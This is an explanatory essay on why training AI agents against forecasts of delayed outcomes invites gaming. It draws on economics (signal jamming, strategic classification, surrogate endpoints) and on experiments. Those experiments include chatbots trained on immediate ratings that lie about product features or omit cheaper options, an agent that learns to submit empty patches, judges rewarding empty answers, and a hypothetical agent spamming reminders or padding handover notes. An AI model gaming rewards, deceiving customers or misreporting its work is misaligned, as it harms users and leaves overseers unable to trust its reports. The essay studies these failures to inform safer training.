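A limit on *K* restricts how far a policy moves from the initial policy but not in which direction, so a small move can increase the average overestimate while a larger one reduces it. In another of Wahi's examples, an agent starts with three equally likely outputs and the forecaster overrates only one of them, by 1, so the average overestimate is 0.33. A policy that moves towards that output increases the average to 0.40, at a KL divergence of only 0.013. A policy that moves away from it reduces the average to 0.15, at a divergence of 0.280.

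The objection is correct, so a company can't assume the curve from 2022 applies to its own forecaster. But that isn't very reassuring, because during training the company sees only the forecasts, which rise in both good and bad cases. It has to look at real outcomes to learn which case it is in.

### Forecasts of citations as a reward

Two groups have trained language models to propose research ideas, using forecasts of citations as the reward. Citations take years to accumulate, so this is close to the renewal problem. Both groups checked their forecasters against real citations but could not check the proposed ideas that way.

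*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) started with 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period. A forecaster read the titles and abstracts of both papers and predicted which had more citations. It got credit only if it chose the right paper whichever one was shown first. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 58.1% to 77.3% and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 69.7% to 82.7%. On papers from 2025, after the training period, the trained models scored 80.9% and 83.1%.

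The smaller forecaster then provided the reward for a second model, which read papers and proposed several follow-up ideas for each. The forecaster compared every pair of ideas for a paper, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. Three other language models compared an idea from the trained model with one from the same model before training, and voted on which had more potential impact. The trained model's idea won 81.5% of the time for a 30-billion-parameter model and 76.5% for a 4-billion-parameter one.

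A control run makes these numbers harder to interpret. When the reward came from a version of the forecaster that had not yet been trained on citations, the larger model's ideas still won 73.0% of the time. An even contest would give 50%, so about three quarters of the gain appeared without that training. Much of the gain may therefore reflect qualities that language models generally rate highly, whether or not researchers would cite the work. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has carried out the ideas and that the evaluation may not fully reflect their potential impact.

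Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, sorted computer science papers into five classes by citations per year, from almost none to 40 or more. Their forecaster predicted a paper's class from a research goal and an idea extracted from the paper. It chose the correct class 48.0% of the time and came within one class 90.6% of the time. GPT-5 was correct 27.7% of the time, and guessing would be correct about 20% of the time. They converted the predicted class into a reward between 0 and 5 and used it to train an idea generator. They trained the generator and the forecaster on different sets of papers, which reduces the risk that the generator exploits something the forecaster memorised.

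For each of 7,472 goals, three language models judged whether the generated idea was impactful compared with the idea in the real paper. By majority vote, the share of impactful ideas rose from 30.66% before training to 51.66% after it. The share after training was 19.90% with one judge and 81.80% with another, but it rose with all three, so the generator probably didn't just exploit quirks of its own forecaster. However, the judges are language models reading the same text, so they may share errors with the forecaster.

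One sample in the paper suggests how that could happen. The trained generator proposed a system for detecting faked faces and claimed "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets", although nobody had built the system. Kale and colleagues note that the judges rated this idea as more impactful because of its specific technical detail. Both the detail and the invented result could raise the idea's predicted citation class, but only the detail could help anyone do the research.

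These experiments show that language models can forecast citations of existing papers much better than chance, but not that training on the forecasts leads to ideas that more people will cite. The forecast has gone up, and nobody knows how much of the rise is *x* and how much is *z*.

### Forecasts of clicks and purchases as a reward

Advertising companies can check this sooner, because clicks and purchases arrive within days or weeks. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model at Meta that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. Its reward model learned from old advertisements with the same image and target audience but different wording, and predicted which version had the higher click-through rate. Training also penalised AdLlama for moving far from its starting point and for writing long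 texts, because it otherwise tended to write too much.

In a ten-week live test with 34,849 advertisers, half used AdLlama and half used a model that imitated selected advertisements. AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7%, from roughly 3.1% to 3.3% of views (*p* = 0.0296). The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 0.7% to 13%, so the improvement is probably real but its size is quite uncertain. Advertisers using AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their texts.

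This is the best evidence here that training on a forecast can improve the real result, but the conditions were favourable. Meta trained the model in a single round on past data, and advertisers chose which suggestions to use, so they could reject a text that scored well but read badly. Clicks are also only a stand-in for purchases. Jiang and colleagues used them because purchases are rarer and so give a noisier signal.

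*RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a system for search advertisements at Baidu, uses purchases and similar results more directly. In training, each text was rewarded for its predicted conversion rate, which is the chance that someone who sees the advertisement clicks on it and then does what the advertiser wants. The reward also covered accuracy, relevance, variety and compliance with advertising rules. In a live test, the system raised the real conversion rate by 9.19% over the model already in production. A version trained only to imitate good examples raised it by 5.25%, so reinforcement learning added about 3.7% relative to that version.

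Wang and colleagues also trained versions with fewer parts to the reward, and these show what the forecast does without restraints. The first version had a reward only for length and format. The second added the conversion forecast, the third added variety, and the fourth added semantic quality, which covers accuracy, relevance and risky claims. These are their scores after 150 training steps:

| Reward | Predicted conversion rate (%) | Variety | Semantic quality |
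|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format only | 0.128 | 0.478 | 0.881 |
| + conversion forecast | 0.450 | 0.211 | 0.658 |
| + variety | 0.320 | 0.894 | 0.621 |
| + semantic quality | 0.184 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| Full system | 0.203 | 0.965 | 0.939 |

Adding the forecast to the reward, in the second version of the system, more than tripled the predicted conversion rate to 0.450, but the texts became repetitive and semantic quality fell by a quarter. Most of the predicted gain disappeared once the reward also covered variety and semantic quality. The full system, which also penalises the particular words that cause a problem, has a predicted rate less than half that of the second version. Much of the rise in the second version plausibly came from texts that were less accurate or relevant and that the forecaster overrated. Wang and colleagues report live results for the full system but not for the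 second version, so the real conversion rate of the second version's texts is unknown.

| Study | Outcome that the reward predicts | Check on the trained model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | Citations | Three language models as judges | 81.5% and 76.5% wins over the untrained models |
| Kale and colleagues | Citations per year | Three language models as judges | Ideas judged impactful: 30.66% to 51.66% |
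| Jiang and colleagues (AdLlama) | Clicks | Real clicks in a live test | 6.7% increase |
| Wang and colleagues (*RELATE*) | Conversions | Real conversions in a live test | 9.19% increase |

### Rewards for single steps

A developer who wants faster feedback can also reward an agent for good individual steps, without forecasting the final result. For the software company, this might mean a small reward for each correctly imported file. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* that such rewards can make an agent perform worse when the final result is hard to achieve.

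Their agent's task was to fix software bugs. It received 10 points if its change passed the tests, 0 if the change failed, −1 if it submitted without changing anything, and −2 if it never submitted. It also earned small rewards along the way, including 0.1 for each step in the correct format. The agent almost never solved a task, so the 10 points hardly mattered. Taking 20 extra steps in the correct format would offset the −2 penalty for never submitting, if the agent had that many steps left.

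When the researchers added all the rewards, the share of tasks in which the agent submitted anything fell from 47.6% to 1.4% in 100 training steps. They attribute this to a conflict between the step rewards and the final goal, which the agent exploited. They then *gated* the step rewards, counting them only if the final reward reached a set level. The share of tasks with a submission rose to 93.8% after 75 steps, then fell to 80.6% after 100.

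Gating prevented the collapse, but the share of tasks the agent solved stayed at 0.2%. At the 75-step peak, it had changed the code in only 22.4% of tasks, which implies that most of its submissions were empty. An empty submission lost 1 point instead of 2, and the agent had apparently learned to take the smaller penalty. Gating also requires the final result. Sun and colleagues had this as soon as the tests had run, but the software company would have to wait a year to know whether the rewards for the first afternoon should count.

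## How agents raise a forecast without improving the outcome

A forecaster learns which signs in the log usually come before a renewal, but it can do this accurately without learning whether those signs cause the renewal. An agent that can produce the signs itself can then raise the forecast without changing the outcome. This can happen even if the forecaster was right, on average, about every group of old accounts, so it is a separate problem from the selection of lucky errors.

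### A sign of renewal need not be a cause

Suppose half of the company's customers find the software useful. If 80% of that half renew and 40% of the other half do, the overall renewal rate is 60%. Customers who find the software useful also log in more, and 80% of them have a busy first day, compared with 20% of the others.

Among 1,000 old accounts, 500 had a busy first day, and 360 of those (72%) renewed. Of the 500 with a quiet first day, 240 (48%) renewed. A forecaster that sees only whether the first day was busy will learn to forecast 0.72 after a busy first day and 0.48 after a quiet one, and both forecasts will be perfectly calibrated.

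Suppose the agent sends so many reminders that every customer has a busy first day. The average forecast rises to 0.72, but the software is no more useful and 60% of customers still renew. This is *gaming*. Alternatively, the agent could configure the software so well that half of the customers who wouldn't have found it useful now do. This *improvement* raises renewals to 70%.

| What the agent does | Average forecast | Actual renewal rate |
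|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.60 | 60% |
| Sends reminders | 0.72 | 60% |
| Sends reminders that annoy some customers | 0.72 | 55% |
| Makes the software useful to more customers | 0.636 | 70% |

The reminders add 0.12 to the agent's average reward. The better configuration adds only 0.036, because some customers who find the software useful still have a quiet first day. If the agent already sends the reminders, every account has the highest forecast, so the agent gets no additional reward for improving the configuration.

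*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) formalises this distinction. It studies people who adapt to a rule that judges them, such as job applicants whom a company screens partly by their contributions to open-source software. An applicant who starts contributing to impress the company becomes a better engineer if contributing builds skill, but not if skilled engineers simply contribute more. Records of past applicants could look the same in both cases.

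They define the improvement that a rule *f* causes as

*I*(*f*) = average outcome after people adapt to *f* − average outcome before.

The rule incentivises improvement if *I*(*f*) is above zero and gaming otherwise. In the table, *I* is 0.10 for the better configuration, 0 for the harmless reminders and −0.05 for the annoying reminders. But the classification depends only on the direction of the change in the outcome. A policy that raised the forecast by 12 points and renewals by 1 point would count as improvement, so the company should also compare the sizes of the two increases.

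Early research on this problem, known as strategic classification, treated every change people made in response to a decision rule as gaming. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025), a survey of the field, separates causal features, which change the outcome when someone changes them, from proxy features, which don't. A student who studies more before applying to a school changes a causal feature, while someone who opens more credit cards to raise a credit score changes a proxy feature. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) proposes a learning algorithm that accounts for both how people change their features in response to a rule and how those changes affect the true outcome.

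### Removing the proxies may not help

The company could try to remove proxies from the forecaster's input and keep only the causes of renewal. But Miller and colleagues show that a rule based entirely on a proxy can still lead to improvement if the easiest way to change the proxy also changes a cause.

In their example, a cause X raises the outcome Y, and Y raises a proxy Z. The rule rewards only Z, but changing X or Z takes effort. Suppose that raising X by *a* and Z by *b* takes *a*²/2 + 5*b*²/8 − *ab*/2 units of effort. The last term means that raising both together takes less effort. Someone who maximizes *b* minus this effort chooses *b* = 1 and *a* = 0.5, so the outcome rises by 0.5. If the last term is +*ab*/2 instead, they choose *b* = 1 and *a* = −0.5, and the outcome falls by 0.5. The rule and the causal relationships are the same in both cases, and only the effort required differs.

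A busy first day could work the same way if the only practical way for the agent to get staff to log in were to make the software worth using. But an AI agent doesn't get tired, so the limits on gaming come from other things, such as a cap on the number of steps, a penalty in the reward, or the difficulty of discovering the behaviour in training. If the agent can message every employee with one command, gaming takes very little effort. The company could make it harder by removing that command.

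To choose the right features, or how hard each should be to change, the company has to know what causes what. Miller and colleagues prove that this requirement is unavoidable, assuming that changing a cause can always improve its effect. They show that a procedure that always finds a rule giving people an incentive to improve the outcome, if one exists, could also reveal the direction of causation between two related variables. One variable is treated as the outcome, and people are able to change only the other. If the procedure finds a rule, the variable people can change causes the outcome; otherwise, the causation runs the other way. Repeating this for every related pair would reveal the direction of every causal arrow, which generally isn't possible from records alone.

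The company therefore can't generally learn from its old accounts whether busy first days cause renewals, however many accounts it has. It could find out with an experiment, by sending reminders to a random half of its customers and comparing renewals, although it would have to wait a year for the results. Miller and colleagues claim only that attempts to avoid such causal questions are unlikely to work, not that the questions are impossibly hard.

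### Surrogates in medicine and economics

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they judge a treatment by an early measurement, such as the size of a tumour, because survival takes years to observe. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for a valid surrogate. Once researchers know the value of the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received should tell them nothing more about the outcome:

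P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate).

Gaming and improvement both break this condition, in opposite directions. When the agent sends reminders to everyone, 60% of customers with a busy first day renew, instead of the usual 72%, so the forecast is too high. After the better configuration, about 77% of customers with a busy first day renew, so the forecast is too low. Predicted reward therefore gives the agent too much credit for the reminders and too little for the better configuration.

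Economists often combine several early measurements into a *surrogate index*, a method that Athey and colleagues described in 2019. They fit a model to old data to predict the long-term outcome from the early measurements, then compare its average prediction with and without a new treatment. This works only if Prentice's condition holds for the measurements taken together and the measurements relate to the outcome in the same way in the old and new data. The renewal forecaster is in effect a surrogate index that the company uses as a reward.

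Adding measurements can make the index more reliable. If the forecaster also had data on how many reminders came before each login, it could learn to give less weight to logins that followed ten reminders. But it could learn this only if enough past accounts had received that many, and nobody had a reason to send ten reminders before the company rewarded an agent for logins.

In the *surrogate paradox*, a treatment improves a surrogate that usually accompanies good outcomes, yet makes the outcome worse. The annoying reminders in the table are an example. Another comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which tested drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats in heart attack survivors. Irregular heartbeats predicted death in these patients, but more of them died on the drugs than on a placebo.

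The paradox is harder to rule out when the treatment is a long series of decisions. *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (Nam, Nie and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of two policies that lead to exactly the same states until the last step, where one earns 100 and the other 0, so no early measurement can distinguish them. The paper therefore uses a weaker condition that covers only one old policy and one new policy. Given the same early observations, both policies must have the same average later results. The old policy must also sometimes produce every early pattern that the new one produces.

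Nam and colleagues tested this approach in simulations of HIV and sepsis treatment. With data from only 10% of the full treatment period, they could tell whether a new policy would do better than the old one, even in cases where the condition probably didn't hold exactly. This is encouraging for a company that wants to evaluate a new agent early, but their method estimates the value of a policy that somebody has already chosen. When an agent is trained on predicted reward, training keeps changing the policy to increase the estimate, which favours any policy whose early signs look better than its later results.

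### People who rate advice before they act on it

Many developers train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare or rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they prefer. If someone rates advice before acting on it, the rating is partly a forecast of how well the advice will work. The model can raise that forecast by making the person too optimistic.

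In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with chatbots that helped simulated customers choose products, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation, a customer had one requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and three options to choose from. The chatbot could see the price and eight features of each option, but the customer had to ask about the features.

Liang and colleagues gave each customer's decision a *true utility*. It was 0 if the customer chose nothing and −1 if the choice didn't meet the requirement. If the choice met the requirement, the utility was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the customer paid. Paying $1,000 when the cheapest suitable option cost $800 would score 0.8.

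The language model Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customers and provided the training feedback by choosing which of two conversations gave better service. With *immediate feedback*, it compared them before receiving any information about how the purchase had turned out. With *partial hindsight*, it first received information about whether the chosen item met the requirement. With *oracle hindsight*, it received full information. For each task, the researchers used 10,000 comparisons to train smaller chatbots with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

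They used two main training methods. PPO first trains a reward model on the comparisons and then optimises the chatbot against it. DPO trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons. These are the results for the smaller chatbot in the shopping task, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

| Training | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
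| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With PPO and immediate feedback, customers were almost completely satisfied, but their average utility was −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below 0, so at least 71% of customers must have bought something that didn't meet their requirement, and they would have done better to buy nothing. As training continued, ratings rose while utility fell. The restaurant and course tasks showed the same pattern.

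In one conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Two of the three options had it, at $1,860 and $1,438. The third cost $1,010, and its resolution was unspecified. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that the third also had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight recommended the $1,438 television.

Hindsight helps because the customer no longer has to predict whether the advice is good. Liang and colleagues simulate the result of the purchase with a separate "world model". They propose keeping the conversation out of its prompt so that the chatbot can't gain by influencing the simulation, though the simulation may still contain mistakes. When they replaced the large world model with the chatbot's own much smaller model, true utility after PPO training was 0.12, slightly below the 0.18 from the large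 model but far above −0.71.

They also prove a limit on how much can go wrong if the rater sees only the first *N* steps of the consequences. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, and rewards lie between *r*_min and *r*_max, the error in comparing two policies is at most

γ^(*N*+1) × (*r*_max − *r*_min) / (1 − γ).

If each month counts 90% as much as the one before and monthly rewards range from 0 to 1, the limit falls from 9 with no hindsight to about 2.5 with twelve months of hindsight. The proof assumes that the rater judges the visible consequences correctly.

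### The same chatbots with real customers

Liang and colleagues then tested two of the larger chatbots, both trained with DPO, in a study of 200 people. Each person had a shopping requirement, asked one of the chatbots about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the item.

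| Measure | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the result. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, people's first ratings did not correlate significantly with their true utility, so these ratings were close to useless as forecasts. The correlation was significant for the other chatbot.

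This is good evidence that training on immediate ratings can produce a chatbot that misleads people. It's weaker evidence about how often this happens in commercial training, because the training feedback came from a language model. Liang and colleagues compared that model with people in ten other scenarios. Its store preference matched the majority's in all ten, and its actions matched 95% of the time, but the sample was small. The study also used small models and a customer with no way to check the chatbot's claims.

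The effects extended beyond shopping. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, a test of whether a model can recognise made-up information, the original model was right 57% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 50% after immediate-feedback training on the shopping task, but was 58% after hindsight training.

The chatbot could also exploit partial hindsight by withholding information the customer would never see, though it had stopped lying about what the customer would see later. In another conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, one for $950 and one for $770, but the chatbot mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and later learned that it did have adjustable racks. Since partial hindsight covers only the purchased item, the customer never found out about the cheaper one.

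Applying this to renewals would also be harder. In the shop, the result of a purchase depends on a table of product features. To simulate a renewal, the company would need to model how a real customer uses the product over a year, which is at least as hard as building the original forecaster.

### An earlier experiment and its flaws

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported a similar effect a few months earlier in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which other researchers often cite as an example of models learning to mislead people under ordinary training. In their experiment, a quick human judgement served as the forecast, and a slower check provided the outcome. People had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or ten minutes to judge a computer program.

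After training, people approved the models' answers more often, by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in two versions of the reading task and 14.3 points in programming. The answers were barely more accurate. People also accepted more of the wrong ones:

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
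| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the reading task, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In programming, they wrote code that was harder to read and often passed every test the human judges thought of.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found serious problems (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). In the reading task, the reward models never received the passage, so they couldn't check an answer against it. The model in training received only about the first 482 tokens, which in 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question, according to GPT-4o. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model ended up choosing A for almost every question, or B for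 almost every question.

They then repeated the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model, full passages and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. The original decline in accuracy therefore depended on details of the setup.

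Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information, although Wen et al.'s paper doesn't mention this. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, and note that this has happened in real products trained on user feedback. They tested only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the human study. The reading results are poor evidence about ordinary training, but the programming task had milder problems, including descriptions cut short in about a third of cases, so its results may still partly hold.

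In the failed replication, training led to improvement when the model could find the right answer and the reward model could check it. When neither was possible, the model could raise its reward only by sounding more convincing. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot always had the facts and could have told the truth, but the customer couldn't check them. A renewal forecaster is in a similar position to the customer if it reads the agent's handover note but can't open the account to see whether the data import worked.

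### Model judges can reward empty answers

Using a language model as the forecaster avoids the cost of human raters, but model judges can be fooled too. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested judges that are given a question and its correct answer and decide whether a model's answer matches. The judges often accepted answers that contained no solution, only a colon or an opening such as "Thought process:". The researchers discovered this in a failed training run, where the model had stopped solving problems and was writing only short openings, which the judge kept rewarding.

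These judges were given the correct answer, which a renewal forecaster never has. Adding empty answers marked as wrong to a judge's training data made the judge much more resistant to this trick. But the developers could do this only because they had noticed the problem, and empty answers are easy to notice.

Cues such as length and unverifiable claims can be harder to catch. Wen and colleagues describe earlier work in which a reward model learned from votes on a question-and-answer website, and a model trained against it wrote longer but worse answers. In the shopping experiment, the simulated customers gave nearly perfect ratings to chatbots that lied to them about product features. Like the citation judges that preferred an idea with an invented "state-of-the-art" result, these customers treated claims they could not verify as evidence. A handover note that lists ten completed checks could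 raise a renewal forecast in the same way, whether or not the agent did the checks.

### Whether the agent has to understand its forecaster

Most theory of strategic classification assumes that people know the rule used to classify them and choose the best response to it. Podimata notes that people rarely know that much, and that researchers have begun to study partial knowledge but haven't agreed on a standard model.

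An agent in training can game a forecaster without knowing that the forecaster exists. If some rollouts include more reminders and receive a forecast of 0.72 instead of 0.48, the training update makes reminders more common. The model that wrote only empty openings and the one that always chose the same letter could both have learned to do so in this way. Trial and error is also enough to explain the false claims about televisions. The chatbots probably made some false claims by mistake at first, and the simulated customers preferred the conversations that contained them. With DPO, the chatbot didn't need to try new answers during training, because it learned from a fixed set of comparisons. The surrogate paradox can occur without any agent, for example in a trial of a heart drug.

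Wen and colleagues' programming results are more ambiguous. The researchers suggest that their model may have learned to predict which tests the human judges would write. But the training reward came from the two simplest tests for each problem, and the judges also tended to write simple tests. A program that handled only simple cases would pass both sets of tests, even if the model had not learned that anyone would check its programs.

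Other kinds of gaming do require information about the forecaster. An agent might read the company's documentation, learn that the forecaster sees only the first page of the handover note, and put all the bad news on the second. It might also know common weaknesses of model judges from published research, and try to exploit them before ever being rewarded for it. Trial and error could produce the same behaviour, but this becomes less likely as the plan gets longer.

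The two kinds of gaming should respond differently if the company switches to a forecaster that ignores logins and tells the agent so. An agent that learned by trial and error to send reminders will probably keep sending them until further training makes them less common. If the reminders stop before any further training, the agent was probably using what it knew about the forecaster.

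## Retraining the forecaster on the agent's own results

The obvious response to gaming is to keep retraining the forecaster. As each account reaches its renewal date, the company adds the log and the result to the training data. If reminders have made busy first days useless for predicting renewal, retraining on the new data will lower the forecasts.

Retraining corrects the forecasts, but only after a delay, and the agent may still gain by manipulating them afterwards. Both problems arise even if nobody acts on the forecasts and they therefore can't affect the renewals.

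### The newest results describe an old agent

The company learns the results of today's set-ups in twelve months, and by then training has changed the agent. How much depends on how often the developer updates it. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, produces a new version of its model every five hours from its users' interactions with the current one. If the software company updated its agent that often, the agent would go through about 1,750 updates before the first result arrived (8,760 hours divided by 5), compared with 52 if the company updated it weekly.

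Retraining doesn't shorten the wait for results. Suppose the agent starts sending reminders in month 3. The first affected accounts come up for renewal in month 15, and until then training keeps favouring the reminders. Once the results arrive, about 120 accounts are enough to distinguish a 60% renewal rate from a forecast of 72%, by the same statistical standards as before. More accounts therefore wouldn't help much, because the company would still have to wait for the renewals. If the agent then finds another way to raise the forecast, the company won't find out for another year.

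### A correct forecast can still reward the reminders

Suppose 95% of rollouts now include reminders, which make every first day busy without changing renewals. The forecaster's input includes how busy the first day was but not whether reminders caused it. The company waits for these accounts' results and then retrains the forecaster on them.

Almost all busy first days now come from reminders, so about 60% of customers with a busy first day renew. Quiet first days occur only in the 5% of rollouts without reminders, and 48% of customers with a quiet first day renew, as before. The retrained forecaster correctly forecasts 0.60 after a busy first day and 0.48 after a quiet one.

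A rollout with reminders now always earns 0.60, while one without them earns 0.60 half the time and 0.48 the other half, averaging 0.54. Retraining has halved the extra reward for sending reminders, from 0.12 to 0.06.

| Situation | Average forecast with reminders | Average forecast without | Renewals with reminders | Renewals without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.72 | 0.60 | 60% | 60% |
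| After retraining, harmless reminders | 0.60 | 0.54 | 60% | 60% |
| After retraining, annoying reminders | 0.55 | 0.52 | 55% | 60% |

In the last row, the reminders lose the company 5 renewals per 100 accounts, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster still rewards the agent for sending them. With these numbers, sending reminders would increase the agent's reward as long as the renewal rate among customers who receive them stayed above about 47%.

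### Signal jamming

Economists call this *signal jamming*, which means inflating a signal that an observer uses to judge, even when the observer expects the inflation. The idea goes back to the model of *career concerns* in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmstrom, 1999), which first appeared in 1982. In the model, no contract ties a worker's pay to results. Employers set each period's wage according to the output they expect, which depends on how able they think the worker is. They judge ability from past performance, so the worker has a reason to influence what they learn from it. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) fixed some mathematical errors in the paper and found that its results stayed qualitatively the same.

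A one-period version shows why the inflation persists. The observer sees a signal

*s* = *q* + *b* + *e*,

where *q* is the quality the observer wants to know, *b* is the inflation and *e* is noise that averages zero. The observer can't see *b* but expects it to be *B*, and subtracts that amount. If average quality is *m*, the observer's best estimate of quality is

*m* + *w*(*s* − *B* − *m*).

The weight *w* is the share of the variance that comes from quality, as in the earlier formula for noisy forecasts. It is 1/2 if quality and noise have equal variance.

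Suppose the agent's payoff is this estimate minus the cost of inflating, which is *b*²/2. On average, the payoff is

*m* + (*b* − *B*)/2 − *b*²/2.

Extra inflation raises the estimate at a rate of 1/2 and the cost at a rate of *b*, so the agent inflates until *b* = 1/2. The observer's expectation *B* doesn't affect this choice, because the agent can't change *B*. An observer who understands the agent's incentives will expect an inflation of 1/2, subtract it, and be right on average. The agent then bears a cost of 1/8 and gains nothing.

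It would do even worse by stopping. These are its average payoffs, measured from *m*:

| Agent's choice | Observer expects no inflation | Observer expects 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| No inflation | 0 | −1/4 |
| Inflation of 1/2 | +1/8 | −1/8 |

Whatever the observer expects, the agent earns 1/8 more by inflating.

In general, with this cost, the agent inflates the signal by *w*. If the signal becomes less noisy and *w* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so does the inflation. Giving the forecaster more reliable early evidence can therefore increase the agent's incentive to manipulate it.

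### Managers who borrow from next year

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) applies signal jamming to managers who care about their company's share price. Investors use current earnings to forecast future earnings. Managers can raise this year's earnings at the expense of next year's, for example by spending less on client service, and investors can't tell this apart from a real improvement.

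Let *r* be the interest rate, *π* the fraction of their shares that managers sell each year, and *w* the weight that investors give to current earnings. An extra dollar of earnings today raises the forecast for every future year by *w*, which raises the share price by *w*/*r*. Managers keep borrowing from next year until the last dollar they gain today costs next year's earnings

(1 + *r*)/(1 − *π*) × (1 + *πw*/*r*).

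With an interest rate of 10%, the company should never give up more than $1.10 next year for a dollar today. But if managers sell a tenth of their shares each year and investors give current earnings a weight of one half, the formula gives $1.83. Investors expect this and discount the earnings correctly, so the managers damage the company without misleading investors.

Stein compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma and rejects the argument that "since managers can't systematically fool the market, they won't bother trying". The equivalent argument about AI training would be that an agent has nothing to gain from gaming a forecaster that is regularly retrained.

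Stein's own evidence from real companies is only suggestive. In 1985, a change in accounting rules forced the chip maker Analog Devices to count the expenses of the small technology firms it funded against its own earnings. Its yearly investment in those firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its in-house research spending kept growing. This is a single case, and the company reported their expenses separately, so investors could have allowed for them.

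Stein also explains why this behaviour is hard to detect. Managers are least likely to sacrifice the investments that appear most clearly in the accounts, such as factories. An agent trained on predicted reward could likewise keep doing the work that the log records and neglect work that helps the customer only in month six. Checking the forecaster's calibration would not reveal this neglect, so the company would have to compare actual renewals under this agent with renewals under one that doesn't game the forecast. If the gaming is harmless to customers, even that comparison would show no difference.

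### How an AI agent differs from a manager

The most important difference from Stein's model favours the company, which can record every message its agent sends. Stein's model works only if investors can't see the borrowing. If the forecaster's inputs included which logins followed reminders, retraining would lead it to forecast 0.55 for accounts with annoying reminders and an average of 0.60 for accounts without them. Sending annoying reminders would then reduce the agent's reward. However, the forecaster would still lack some important information, such as whether a data import worked.

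Managers also have a stake in next year's earnings, which limits how much they borrow. An agent trained only on predicted reward has no stake in the renewal, like a manager who sells every share immediately. In Stein's formula, *π* is then 1 and the cost that managers will accept becomes infinite, so something else, such as a cap on messages, has to limit the gaming.

A manager in these models also works out how investors will react. An agent trained with GRPO doesn't have to, because GRPO responds only to differences between attempts at the same task. If the retrained forecaster subtracts 0.1 from every attempt's forecast to allow for expected gaming, those differences and the resulting update stay the same. Retraining changes what the agent learns only if it lowers the forecasts for gamed attempts relative to the others. If every attempt contains the same reminders, comparing attempts won't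 teach the agent to drop them, so they will probably stay.

### Strategic classification as a game

Strategic classification, a theory Hardt and colleagues introduced in 2016, is more general than signal jamming, which assumes a particular kind of signal and observer. As Podimata describes it, the decision-maker first announces a rule for classifying people. Each person sees the rule and changes their features to maximize the value of the result minus the effort or expense of the change. The decision-maker then applies the rule to the changed features. The decision-maker therefore tries to choose a rule that will be accurate after people respond.

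For example, suppose a bank wants to lend to applicants whose true score is at least 0.6. A loan is worth 1 to an applicant, and raising a reported score costs 5 per unit, so applicants will raise their scores by up to 0.2 to get one. If the bank lends to everyone with a reported score of at least 0.6, applicants with true scores as low as 0.4 will qualify. If the bank allows for this by raising the threshold to 0.8, only applicants with a true score of at least 0.6 will find it worthwhile to reach it, and every decision will be correct. But the manipulation will continue, because applicants with true scores between 0.6 and 0.8 will have to inflate their reported scores to get a loan.

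Hardt and colleagues found efficient, nearly optimal rules for cases where the cost of a change is the cost of the new features minus the cost of the old ones. They also proved that learning a good rule can be impossible when costs don't take this form. Their method requires more than retraining, because the decision-maker has to predict how people will respond to a rule before using it. Most of this research assumes the decision-maker knows people's costs. The software company doesn't know how hard it is for its agent to produce a given pattern in the log, and the difficulty can change with every update.

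### Repeated retraining in language models

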